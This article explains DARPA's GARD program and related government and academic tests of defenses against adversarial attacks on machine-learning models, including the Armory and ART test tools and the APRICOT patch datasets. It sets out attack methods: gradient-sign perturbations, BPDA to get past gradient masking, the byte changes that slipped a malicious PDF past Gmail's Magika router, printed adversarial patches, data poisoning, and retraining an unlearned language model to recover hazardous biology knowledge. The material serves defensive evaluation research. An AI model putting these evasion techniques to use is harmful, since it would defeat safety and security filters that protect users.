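# DARPA's GARD program and other government tests of AI defenses against attackers who know the model

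## What it means for an attacker to know the model and its defense

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate attempt to make the model give a wrong answer, most often by altering its input. For example, an attacker might put stickers on a road sign or change a few bytes in an email attachment. Researchers have proposed many defenses, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers soon broke most of them. Governments have since paid for tests to find out which defenses work. The largest public effort was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, planned in 2019 and wound down in 2024. The result of any such test depends heavily on whether the attacker has the model itself, and whether they know the defense and have designed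 the attack around it.

### How a gradient guides an attack

A simple classifier might decide whether a picture shows a truck from two measurements, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It computes a score, s = 3x₁ − 2x₂, and outputs "truck" when the score is above zero. The numbers 3 and −2 are its weights, which are set during training. An input of (0.5, 0.6) scores 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the output is "truck".

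Now suppose an attacker may change each measurement by at most 0.1. The attacker can use the gradient to choose the direction of each change. The gradient lists how fast the score rises as each input value rises, and for this classifier it is the weights, (3, −2). To lower the score, the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂. The new input, (0.4, 0.7), scores 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, so the classifier no longer detects the truck. The other three ways of changing both measurements by 0.1 fail, with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Someone who did not know the weights would have one chance in four of guessing the right directions, and almost no chance with a thousand measurements.

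The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows exactly how to reverse the score of a linear classifier like this one. The attacker doubles the score, divides it by the sum of the weights' absolute values, and moves every feature by that amount in the direction opposite to its weight's sign. Here the amount is 0.6 / 5 = 0.12, which changes the score from 0.3 to −0.3. Any move larger than half that amount, 0.06, is enough to make the score negative.

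Real inputs have far more features, which helps the attacker. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that if each of n features moves by ε, and the average weight has size m, the score shifts by ε × m × n. In the truck example, that is 0.1 × 2.5 × 2 = 0.5. With a thousand features and weights of the same average size, changing each feature by 0.0002 shifts the score just as much. Random noise of that size barely changes the score, because the increases and decreases it causes tend to cancel.

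For a neural network the gradient differs from one input to the next, but the routine that computes gradients during training also computes this one cheaply. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the resulting attack as

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where η is the change to the input x, y is the correct label, J is the error that training tries to reduce, and θ stands for the weights. The attacker needs θ to evaluate the formula, which is why possession of the weights matters so much. On a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% while moving no pixel by more than 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Later attacks take many small steps of this kind and recompute the gradient after each.

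The altered input is an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, though much of the literature reserves it for inputs that the model handled correctly before a small change. The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can change the input. For several defenses, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses a budget that lets each pixel change by up to 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1, or 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

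With an adversarial patch, the attacker may print or paste any pattern, but only within one area of the scene. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes related physical attacks, including black and white stickers on road signs and printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves, sometimes only when a hidden trigger appears in the input.

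### Knowing the model, knowing the defense

With white-box access, the attacker knows the model in full, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, but can still use these to find attacks. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can make small changes to the input and estimate the gradient from how the score changes. If it returns only labels, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box access falls between the two, as when the attacker knows the model but not the filter in front of it.

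An attacker who cannot inspect the target can also mount a transfer attack, which GARD's documents call a blind attack. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model for the same task, uses full access to its gradients to craft adversarial examples, and sends those to the target. Models that learn the same task tend to share weaknesses, so a fair number of the examples also work on the target.

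All of that concerns the model. Knowledge of the defense is a separate matter, and the two combine freely:

| | Oblivious attack (ignores the defense) | Adaptive attack (designed against the defense) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker has the weights | Follows gradients of the bare model | Follows gradients of model and defense together |
| Attacker lacks the weights | Trains a substitute on ordinary labeled data | Trains a substitute on the defended system's own answers |

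*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) shows how much an attacker's knowledge of the defense can matter. One defense Carlini and Wagner studied added an eleventh class, reserved for adversarial examples, to a classifier of handwritten digits. They first crafted attacks on the original, unprotected classifier, with full access to its weights, and the protected version flagged 98.5% of them. When they aimed the same algorithm at the protected version, it succeeded every time, and the average distortion rose by only about 10%.

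Gilmer and colleagues explain why the first result looks good. An attack that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed population of inputs, so the defender can collect samples from it and train on them. Whoever moves second has the advantage. In an oblivious test the defender moves second, but a real attacker usually does, because the system is already in service.

Published work shows the same confusion. One team proposed a network that cleans images before a classifier reads them and called its tests "white-box", but acknowledged that the attacks were oblivious to the defense. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran a standard gradient attack through the cleaning network and the classifier as one system. This reduced accuracy to 0% without changing any pixel by more than 4/255 of its range. Some of the confusion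 is over the term "white-box" itself. NIST and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner include knowledge of the defense in the white-box setting, but others plainly have not.

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested the less familiar case in the table's lower right cell by attacking nine defenses without using their weights. They replaced the original labels on training images with the defended system's answers and trained a substitute model on the relabeled images, so the substitute learned the defense's behavior as well as the model's. Seven of the nine defenses improved security by less than 25% over having no defense.

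### Why testers assume the worst

One reason to assume that the attacker has full knowledge is that it makes tests of a defense more informative. Because an attacker needs only one way through, a defender has to show that there is none, and random trials are nearly useless for that. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An attacker who has the model's weights can search for failures directly, so if even that attacker finds none, the result is evidence that the defense works.

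Carlini and colleagues hold that a defense that survives a white-box evaluation will also survive black-box attackers. Mahmood and colleagues reply that this does not always hold because of gradient masking, in which a defense hides useful gradients without removing the underlying weakness. A gradient attack then fails, while a cruder black-box method may still succeed. Both are right, since they mean different things by white-box. An attacker with the weights can always ignore the gradients and run the cruder method, so the claim holds for the strongest white-box attacker, but not for one limited to a single gradient algorithm. A careful tester therefore runs both kinds of attack.

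Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about how it works except a small secret such as a key. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning, where they say a defender's secret must be easy to replace if it leaks and must not be extractable by querying the system. A model's weights make a poor secret by this standard, because replacing them means training again and an attacker can approximate them well enough with substitute models. Often the owner has also published them.

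Gmail, for example, used a small neural network called Magika to identify the type of each attachment and route it to the right malware scanner. Google had released Magika as open source. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that Gmail ran the same weights, so they could use the public copy to craft their files. By changing 13 bytes in each file, in places such as comments where the change does no harm, they made Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats. With Google's permission, they sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, and it arrived. They had to strip the file's extension first, because other Gmail checks rely on it.

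To test whether keeping the model private would protect it, Nasr and colleagues trained a fresh private copy and attacked it using substitute models. Attacks built on a single substitute succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, compared with 90% when the attacker had the real weights. As they trained more substitutes and attacked them all at once, the success rate rose back toward 90%. Their defense, which Google put into service, uses a secret key to scramble the input with one round of a standard cipher before the network reads it. A well-resourced attacker then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The key is a smaller secret than a set of weights, but it only partly meets the first of Kerckhoffs' modern conditions, because the network learns from bytes scrambled under one key and a leaked key means training a new network. An attacker who obtained both the key and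 the weights would still get through.

### The objection that the test is too harsh

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that attackers outside the laboratory use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have given these defenses low priority as a result. In one of their cases, which NIST recounts, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without optimizing the changes. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same complaint about network intrusion detectors, because outsiders don't have their gradients and cannot easily query them.

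Gilmer and colleagues also criticized the small perturbation budgets. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make changes no human could notice, but found none. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over or put a bag on it.

Training a model to withstand white-box attacks also lowers its accuracy. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, called the white-box attacker unrealistic and trained a model to resist only transfer attacks from publicly available models. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it was right 62% of the time under the strongest such attack, against 36% for the best model trained to withstand white-box attacks. On untouched images it scored 78%, close to the 80% of an undefended model, while the white-box-trained model scored 63%. But the defense assumes an attacker who cannot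 train a model or send many queries, and Nasr and colleagues did train substitute models to attack the private copy of Magika.

Nasr and colleagues accept much of the objection, agreeing that gradient attacks are rarely the easiest way to achieve an attacker's goal. In Gmail, they found that misleading the router was easier than disguising malware from the scanner behind it. Their attack was a demonstration, so it doesn't refute the claim about what criminals actually do, but it does show that an attacker can have full knowledge of a deployed model.

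The two camps are largely answering different questions. A white-box, adaptive test is a poor predictor of the attacks a spam filter will face next month, and a company that defends only against that test may be wasting money. But a milder test can't show whether a defense has removed a weakness or only hidden it. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-budget tests match real threats badly, yet they think a model that fails them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a model will hold up under those conditions.

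### Crafting inputs and changing weights

Someone who has a model's weights can also alter them. In the Gmail case, the classifier ran on Google's servers, and the attacker could change only the attachment. GARD's attackers also targeted a model that someone else controlled. But a person who downloads an open-weight language model can retrain their copy, and input filters can't prevent that.

A model's resistance to attacks through its input is a poor guide to its resistance to tampering. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) took a language model that scored 0.70 on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and used several published methods to make it unlearn the subject. The most successful method lowered its score to 0.26, about what guessing would earn. The best input attack then raised the score to only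 0.28, while the best attack that tampered with the model's internals raised it to 0.66. The study also found that 16 steps of further training could undo state-of-the-art unlearning methods. Retraining attacks generally recovered more than the best input attacks did, so testers can use retraining to make a cautious estimate of what future input attacks might achieve. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, have since built a common test for tampering and applied nine kinds of it to 21 open-weight models.

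## How GARD was organized and what its rules allowed

DARPA announced GARD on February 6, 2019, in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*, and called for research proposals six days later. In the announcement, Hava Siegelmann, the program's first manager, complained that researchers had "rushed ahead" while paying little attention to their models' weaknesses. She wanted machine learning that was "incapable of being deceived".

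In its 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA wrote that most defenses worked only against the particular attacks their designers had in mind. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs, looked more promising, but it was slow and protected only against changes measured in one predetermined way. An attacker who altered the input in some other way could still succeed. DARPA therefore refused to fund defenses against single attacks and asked for defenses against whole classes of threat.

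DARPA wanted GARD to produce a theory of what makes a model defensible, general defense algorithms, and a framework for evaluating which defense works best in a given situation with the resources available.

### The teams

DARPA kept the people who built defenses apart from the people who tested them. Theory teams would look for the causes of vulnerability and determine how well a defense could perform under stated threats. Defense teams, whose work DARPA called the heart of the program, would produce working algorithms and identify their breaking points. DARPA expected to fund several teams for this research but only one to build the testbed, the software in which every defense would run. That team would also supply the attacks and some simple, known defenses as baselines for comparison. A Government Evaluator, whom DARPA did not recruit through this call, would design the scenarios and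 run the evaluations.

An organization could bid for both kinds of work, but if DARPA chose it for theory or defense, it could not help build the testbed. DARPA said this was to avoid conflicts of interest. The rule also guards against honest mistakes, like the one made by the team whose "white-box" tests ignored its own image-cleaning network.

The separation was incomplete, because DARPA invited every performer, its word for a funded team, to join the discussion of scenarios and attacks. It also promised ample notice before each evaluation. The government would define the set of published attacks at the outset and revise it before evaluation events. These rules make the contest between teams fair, but they also let defenders prepare for known attacks with notice that a real attacker would not give.

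Bruce Draper, who ran the program after Siegelmann, counted about 15 partners in a 2023 podcast interview, Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*. He said universities developed most of the algorithms, while companies and other organizations, including IBM, MITRE and Two Six Technologies, did most of the work on testing. DARPA (2021) also named the University of Chicago and Google Research among the contributors to the program's public tools. It credited MITRE with the scenarios, which the 2019 plan assigned to the Government Evaluator, so MITRE probably filled at least part of that role.

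Intel led one of the defense teams, with the Georgia Institute of Technology as its partner. Intel described the work as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The team's first task was to improve object detection by checking whether a model's detections are coherent in space, time and meaning. For instance, an object in one video frame should normally still be there in the next.

### The plan for 48 months

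DARPA divided the program into three phases, each with harder systems to defend and a stronger attacker.

| Phase | Months | Systems to defend | Attacks listed for the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–12 | One sensor: still images, a single audio source or a single video camera | Altered inputs and poisoned training data |
| 2 | 13–30 | Several sensors, such as multiple cameras or audio sources | Black-box attacks, combinations of attacks, backdoors and more attack resources |
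| 3 | 31–48 | Several kinds of sensor together, such as audio with video, plus active and adaptive defenses | White-box attacks and still more attack resources |

In Phase 3, "adaptive" describes the defense. DARPA had in mind systems that could choose what data to collect or adjust as an attack changed. Siegelmann's model for this was the immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better the next time.

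Every defense team had to work on still images and add audio, video or both. Teams could defend against poisoning, attacks on a finished model, or both. DARPA thought that much of the earlier research had used image collections too simple to be informative, so it told teams to expect data on the scale of ImageNet or larger. It planned two reviews a year, with the main evaluation toward the end of each phase.

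At least one scenario per phase would take place in the physical world. A defense that screens digital files for tampering cannot detect a sticker on a street sign, because the sticker is part of the scene and the image file has not been altered. DARPA objected that published attacks often assumed unlimited computing power, and it required teams to measure the time and resources their methods used.

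### White-box attacks arrived early

DARPA told bidders to base their cost estimates on a start date of December 1, 2019. Phase 3 would then begin in June 2022, and the schedule first lists white-box attacks as a new capability in that phase. In other passages of the call, DARPA promises scenarios with a range of attacker knowledge, so it may not have intended the order to be strict.

Starting with weak attackers is a poor way to find out which ideas deserve more funding. A team could work for 30 months on a defense that stops outsiders, then learn in Phase 3 that anyone with the model's weights can defeat it. Still, the approach has some merit, because anyone can send inputs to a public system while stealing its weights takes more effort, and new methods need time to mature.

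The evaluators planned to use white-box attacks two years ahead of the schedule, along with adaptive attacks, which the schedule did not list. Armory's *Scenarios*, part of the documentation for the program's testbed, includes two scenarios dated June 2020, the seventh month on the assumed calendar. In one, a model sorts satellite and aerial images into 45 kinds of scene, and in the other, a model identifies which of 40 people is speaking. The evaluators said they would test defenses in both scenarios against "black-box, white-box, and adaptive attacks".

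The gap may have been somewhat smaller in practice, because the program seems to have started late. I-Connect007 published Intel's announcement, *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks*, on April 10, 2020, and DARPA's funding ran into 2024 instead of ending in late 2023. But a later start would put June 2020 even closer to the beginning of Phase 1, so the plan clearly changed either way.

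The meaning of "black-box" also changed. In the 2019 call, it described attackers who could query the target. In the June 2020 scenarios, it meant a transfer attack, built on a model or dataset that the evaluators had held back or, for speech, on a second model that processed sound differently. A defense could pass this test without facing an attacker who sends thousands of queries and learns from the answers.

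The scenarios set out how defenses were meant to be tested, but the evaluators did not always meet that standard in their own reference tests. For the satellite scenario, they tested the baseline defense, a form of image compression, only against attacks crafted on the undefended model. Carlini and Wagner had shown that this kind of test, which assumes an attacker unaware of the defense, is misleading.

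Some test material could not be adapted to new defenses. A scenario from December 2020 used more than 1,000 photographs of scenes containing printed adversarial patches, which targeted three known detector designs. The evaluators urged teams to use one of those designs to make the test as close as possible to a white-box evaluation. By July 2021 they had photographs with green screens where the patches would go, so they could generate a new patch for each defense and render it into the scene as if it had been printed.

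Most of the scenario descriptions from July 2021 to January 2022 include an explicit promise of adaptive attacks. A later version of Armory's *Scenarios* still includes it for image classification and speaker identification but omits it for most of the others. An editor may simply have shortened the text. The attacker gained power in at least one scenario, a driving simulation. In January 2022 a patch could alter only the color image, but by October 2022 it could also alter the depth data that the detector used with the image.

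### Could GARD use an attack that nobody had published?

DARPA's call said GARD would "rely exclusively on published attacks" to develop and evaluate defenses, and performers could not invent new attacks to advance their research. This rule seems to forbid adaptive attacks, because nobody can have published an adaptive attack on a new defense when a team submits it. If a project ran short of published attacks, the government would negotiate changes to its statement of work.

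The rule was probably meant, sensibly, to keep money for defenses. By DARPA's own account, attacks were already advancing faster than defenses, and academic researchers were producing new attacks without its help. The list of attacks could still grow after 2019, since the testbed team had to add new ones as researchers published them.

DARPA could reply that adaptive attacks usually build on existing ones. Carlini and Wagner, and later Athalye and Carlini, broke defenses by applying existing algorithms to the protected model. If "published attack" means a published method, the rule allows evaluators to do the same. In its call, DARPA also told the testbed team to adapt attacks "as necessary".

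DARPA told the evaluators to adapt attacks to the evaluation scenarios, giving the physical world and black-box conditions as examples. This is different from adapting an attack to a particular defense. For the driving scenario, the evaluators customized a published patch attack so that it corrected the patch's colors for the scene. This made the attack more realistic, but it would have been the same attack whatever defense a team had submitted.

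To adapt an attack to a defense, somebody has to study how the defense works, guess where it is weak and change the attack to exploit that weakness. Sometimes the published attack will not run against the defense at all. In the July 2021 speech recognition scenario, the baseline defense compressed each recording as an MP3 file, and the evaluators could not score one published attack because it was incompatible with that defense. The missing score is not evidence that the defense was secure, and getting one would have taken some new engineering.

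The reply is therefore most convincing for defenses through which an attacker can compute gradients, because redirecting a known algorithm may be enough to attack them. It is weaker when a defense blocks those gradients or relies on some unusual step, because the evaluator may need to give the attack a new objective. Adapting an attack is then hard to distinguish from inventing one. The evaluators promised adaptive attacks in June 2020, so they evidently read the rule loosely. They were right to, because under a strict reading the program would have measured only how well defenses resist attacks designed for other defenses.

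Even on the generous reading, the rule was awkward for the defense teams, because the best way to learn whether a defense works is to try hard to break it, and inventing a new attack to do so was arguably out of scope. DARPA acknowledged a related problem in December 2021, when it reported that developers often expected a defense to work across many attacks and then found that minor deviations defeated it. Google Research had by then supplied practice defenses that were known to be broken, so that researchers could learn to find the faults themselves. This was a sensible remedy, but it made the quality of a test depend on the skill of whoever ran it, and two defenses with the same score may have been tested with very different amounts of effort.

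### What DARPA left out

GARD covered attacks that make a model behave incorrectly through manipulated inputs, including the data it learns from. DARPA excluded conventional cybersecurity, data theft, privacy, and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to reconstruct information about its training data. Stealing a copy of a model was also out of scope, because the original still works correctly. GARD's white-box testing could therefore cover what an attacker would do with a model's weights, but not how hard the weights would be to steal.

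DARPA also excluded methods that only detect attacks, because it did not regard detection as a full solution. A car that recognizes a doctored stop sign, for example, still has to decide whether to stop. A defense could include a detector, though, and DARPA thought an early warning might let a system cut itself off from further input.

DARPA ruled out robustness to ordinary noise for a different reason. An attacker can reliably produce inputs so unlikely to arise by chance that an engineer concerned with noise could safely ignore them.

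GARD's most consequential exclusion, for a defense-funded program, was military systems and datasets. DARPA described GARD as basic research and specified that its scenarios would not imitate any particular system in military use. Some scenarios were fairly close to military work, such as finding objects in satellite images or classifying terrain from radar, but they used public data.

DARPA reserved the right to restrict work likely to disclose how military systems perform, but it expected to place no publication restrictions on fundamental research under GARD. Outsiders could therefore inspect and rerun the tests. However, a good score in GARD is only indirect evidence about a fielded weapon or surveillance system. A later DARPA program, SABER, set out to address that gap.

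### Managers, money and the end of funding

Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, replaced Siegelmann, who had announced the program. He told the Open Source Initiative that she had to leave DARPA unexpectedly and that he took over shortly before work began. DARPA limits its managers to five years, and at the time of the interview Draper expected to leave within about six months. By April 2024, Alvaro Velasquez was speaking for GARD as a program manager, according to ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024).

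Draper was more modest about the goal than Siegelmann had been. He hoped for a community that would respond to each new attack with a new defense and distribute it quickly through shared software. He did not expect anyone to find a defense that would stay perfect forever, since that had never happened in cybersecurity. He also admitted that theory, the program's first objective, lagged behind practice. Cryptographers can relate a key's length to the security it provides, but Draper said his field still had no equivalent.

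The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, according to budget documents cited in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. The documents also show that DARPA planned to wind the program down in fiscal 2024 and pass its results to other parts of the Defense Department. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for GARD, said some of the tools had already gone to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the department and could adapt them to military needs.

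The defenses Turek called "state-of-the-art" could still have been easy to break, since Carlini and others had documented how weak the state of the art was. The open software was meant to outlast the funding. Draper expected IBM and Two Six Technologies to keep working on it after 2024 and to organize the volunteers and companies he hoped would take over from DARPA.

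## How the open test tools work

GARD's testers relied on two open software tools. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), IBM's Python library of attacks and defenses, began outside the program as a way for academics to share code. Armory, which Two Six Technologies developed for GARD, uses ART to run complete evaluations.

Draper told the Open Source Initiative that ART was for developers and Armory for testers. A developer can use ART to attack a system while building it, then add a published defense. Testers often receive a finished system, perhaps one that their organization bought, and have to find out how vulnerable it is. They also need to run the same test on each system under the same conditions, which a library of attacks can't ensure by itself.

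### One evaluation from start to finish

In one Armory scenario, a model sorts satellite and aerial images into 45 kinds of scene. The tester starts with a configuration file, a short text file that names the dataset, model, attack, defense and metrics. With a single command, Armory runs the whole test from that file and saves the results. To try a larger perturbation budget, the tester edits a number in the file and runs the command again. Anyone else with the file can repeat the test.

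Armory first launches a container, a sealed software environment with fixed versions of every library, because a defense may crash or behave differently with a different version. If a defense needs unusual software, its developers can add it to a standard container and name the modified container in the configuration file, according to Armory's *Docker* guide. A few folders on the tester's computer stay connected to the container, so the data, saved models and results remain after the container is gone.

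Next, Armory loads the images. There are 700 for each kind of scene, of which it reserves about 100 for testing. The images always arrive in the same format, and teams must do any further preparation inside their model. According to Armory's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a common format makes it easier to measure how far an attack has moved an input and to compare defenses. If one team rescaled its images before the attack and another did not, the same perturbation budget would allow a different amount of change for each team.

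Armory then loads the model. In this scenario the evaluators supplied a trained network, DenseNet-121, which teams could replace. Armory puts the model inside an ART wrapper, which provides a fixed set of operations, such as predicting a label or computing the gradient of the error with respect to the input. Attack code calls these operations, so it doesn't have to be written for a particular network or machine-learning framework.

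Armory next applies the defense. The baseline here is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and may also remove some of the attacker's changes. Armory's code converts the image back to ordinary pixel values, compresses it, and converts it again to the scale the network expects. Other kinds of defense act at different points in the process. Some return a modified model, and others filter poisoned examples out of the training data.

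The next step is to run the attack, which in ART is an object whose "generate" method takes clean inputs and returns altered ones. A gradient attack repeatedly gets gradients from the wrapper and uses them to adjust the input. For the satellite scenario, the evaluators required a single pattern that works on every image, either spread thinly over the whole picture or confined to a patch covering at most a quarter of it. They wanted to imitate a physical attack, in which someone has to prepare the pattern in advance.

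Finally, Armory compares the model's answers on clean and attacked images. It measures how much the attack changed the input and how well the model did its task. Armory's *Measurement Overview* describes two scores for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. One compares the model's answers with the truth, and the other compares them with the attacker's target. If an attacker wants the model to label a forest as an airport but the model labels it as a lake, the model's accuracy falls even though the attack has failed.

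Testers can also record how much computing time the attack and the model use, or place probes inside the model to capture intermediate values. For instance, a tester could place a probe just after the compression step to check how much of the attacker's pattern remains.

Poisoning tests take longer because the model has to be trained after the attack. Armory adds a trigger to some of the training examples, lets the defense filter the data, trains the model on what is left, and then tests it. The triggers in Armory's code include a peace sign, bullet holes and the sound of a dog clicker. Armory also provides two artificial filters for comparison with the defense. The random filter removes examples at random, 30% of them by default, so a defense that does no better is worthless. The perfect filter removes every poisoned example and nothing else. It needs the list of poisoned examples, which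 real defenses do not have, so Armory runs it as part of the scenario. The evaluators also measured whether a filter discarded clean examples because they were unusual, since a model trained on the remaining data could do badly on rare cases.

### What a common interface buys

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* (Cankurt, March 2026) counts more than 55 attacks and 30 defenses in the library. A common interface reduces the code needed to test 55 attacks against 30 defenses from 1,650 programs, one for each pairing, to 85 components. It also lets anyone who writes a new attack try it immediately on every compatible defense.

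Compatibility is not guaranteed. The speech attack, for example, would not run against MP3 compression. ART also accepts data only as NumPy arrays, a general-purpose format for numbers in Python, so each exchange with a model requires converting the data out of the model's machine-learning framework and back again. Armory's developers acknowledged that this was inefficient. The framework also cannot automatically compute gradients through steps that take place outside it.

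### Where the automation stops

Changing the attack named in a configuration file takes seconds but does not make the attack adaptive. A library attack follows the gradients the wrapper returns, and a defense can make those gradients useless.

Suppose a defense rounds each measurement to one decimal place before the truck classifier computes its score, 3x₁ − 2x₂. For the input (0.5, 0.6), raising x₁ to 0.501 has no effect, because it rounds back to 0.5. The gradient is zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But the classifier is no less vulnerable than before, because the input (0.4, 0.7) passes through the rounding unchanged and still scores −0.2, so the classifier still misses the truck. This is a simple example of gradient masking, and JPEG compression includes a similar rounding step.

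Attackers can get around such a step with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). *Attack, Defense, and BPDA*, a tutorial for another attack library, AdverTorch, describes how the attacker uses the real component, f, to compute the model's output and a similar, differentiable function, g, to compute the gradient. For rounding, g(x) = x is good enough. The gradient becomes (3, −2) again, and following it takes the attacker straight to (0.4, 0.7).

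The replacement takes one line of mathematics here, but the tester first has to notice that rounding is the obstacle and choose a suitable g. Armory's short tutorial on adaptive attacks leaves those steps to the tester. Its three exercises cover writing a custom attack, replacing the function that supplies gradients, and building a proxy model to attack in place of the defended one. The developers kept the examples simple and referred readers elsewhere for stronger techniques. Google's Self-Study exercises gave GARD's researchers practice at finding a defense's weakness, which is the harder part.

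The tools also make it very easy to run the weaker kind of test, in which the attack isn't adapted to the defense. Armory can load a ready-made set of attacked satellite images, which the evaluators computed against the undefended network. A tester can score any defense on these images in one quick run.

Faults in the test software can also make a defense look better than it is. *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, from the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, lists a fix for a poisoning scenario called Witches' Brew. In this attack, the attacker uses a model's gradients to craft training examples that will make the finished model misread a few chosen images. Armory had been giving the attack an untrained model, so the resulting poison was probably weak and easier to defend against. Open code makes such faults easier for outsiders to find.

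### APRICOT's photographs of printed patches

Physical attacks are hard to test repeatably because the light, distance and camera angle change between trials. MITRE first addressed this by publishing photographs of printed patches. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,011 photographs of 60 patches, which 20 volunteers took with their phones in the summer of 2019. Each volunteer photographed three patches in at least five public places and varied the distance, angle and setting.

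The patches were meant to make an object detector report an object that was not there. A patch on a road might make a self-driving car detect another car and brake, while a bystander would see only a colorful piece of card. For each of three detectors, the researchers made a round and a square patch for each of ten objects, including a person, a cat and a suitcase, for a total of 60 patches.

They had to find patterns that would work from viewpoints they could not predict. Their method, Expectation over Transformation, looks for the patch p that minimizes

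E[ L( f( t(x, p) ), y′ ) ],

where x is a background picture and t pastes the patch into it at a random position, size and rotation. The detector is f, the object the attacker wants it to report is y′, and L measures how far the detector's output is from that goal. E stands for the average over many pictures and placements. A pattern that works only from one angle does badly on this average, so the optimization moves away from it.

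Braunegg and colleagues first pasted the patches into ordinary photographs by computer, then compared the results with the real photographs. They counted a success only when the detector reported, with more than 30% confidence, an object that overlapped the patch. They ignored any reported object more than twice the patch's size, because the detector might have found the bench the patch was lying on. The table gives success rates for patches used on the detector they were made for, which is the white-box case.

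| Detector | Intended object, pasted patch | Intended object, printed patch | Any object, pasted patch | Any object, printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Much of the drop in success from pasted to printed patches comes from size. The pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the picture, while the printed ones typically filled about 2%. Among patches that filled less than a tenth of the picture, the pasted ones also rarely produced the intended object, with success rates of 7%, 3% and 5% on the three detectors, compared with 15%, 1% and 1% for the printed ones. Printing does seem to reduce success at the easier goal of producing any false object, by about half or more even among small patches. But size may explain part of that drop too, since the printed patches were also smaller within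 this group.

Patches did not always work best on the detector they were made for. Those made for SSD produced the intended object 14% of the time on Faster R-CNN but only 6% of the time on SSD. Some detectors are easier to fool, so a transfer attack on a weak detector can succeed more often than a white-box attack on a strong one.

Braunegg and colleagues also tried to detect the patches. They trained a detector on pictures with similar patches pasted in, and it found the printed ones with an average precision of 94%. A second detector, trained on patches of random noise that weren't designed to fool a model, scored almost the same. Both had apparently learned to spot bright, busy shapes. The researchers warned that an attacker with white-box access to the patch detector could probably evade it, perhaps with a pattern closer to the colors and textures of natural scenes.

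APRICOT cannot show whether a defense would stop an attacker who knows about it, because its patches were printed before the defense was built. A defense that scores well on APRICOT's photographs has resisted 60 specific patches, all designed to fool either other models or an undefended version of the same model.

### Green screens and simulated streets

The evaluators solved that problem with green screens in their next dataset, Dynamic APRICOT (DAPRICOT). They photographed 15 scenes, each with green screens of three shapes, and varied the camera's distance, height and angle. The dataset has more than 1,000 photographs, each with a record of the natural lighting. Software can fit a digital patch to the outline of a green screen, adjust it to the recorded light and insert it into the scene.

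An attack can then improve the patch by inserting a pattern, running the defended detector, changing the pattern and trying again. It starts over for the next defense using the same photographs, so each defense can be tested against a patch designed for it, with the same camera positions and lighting. According to MITRE's *APRICOT* page, the older dataset marks each patch only with a rectangular box, which is too little information for this kind of rendering. When DARPA credited APRICOT in 2021 with letting users project objects in 3D, it probably meant DAPRICOT.

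The method does not use printed patches, so the evaluators were careful to call its attacks "physical-like". A quarter of the APRICOT photographs show a patch on bent card, and printers and phone cameras alter colors in ways that a lighting record may not capture.

They later moved to CARLA, an open driving simulator, and produced street scenes, overhead views and videos of pedestrians. The first street set had 165 images, each with a green screen and both color and depth data. In the videos, the attacker had to use the same pattern in every frame, even as the camera's movement changed how it looked. Recomputing the pattern for each frame would make the attack stronger, but an attacker couldn't print a pattern that changes.

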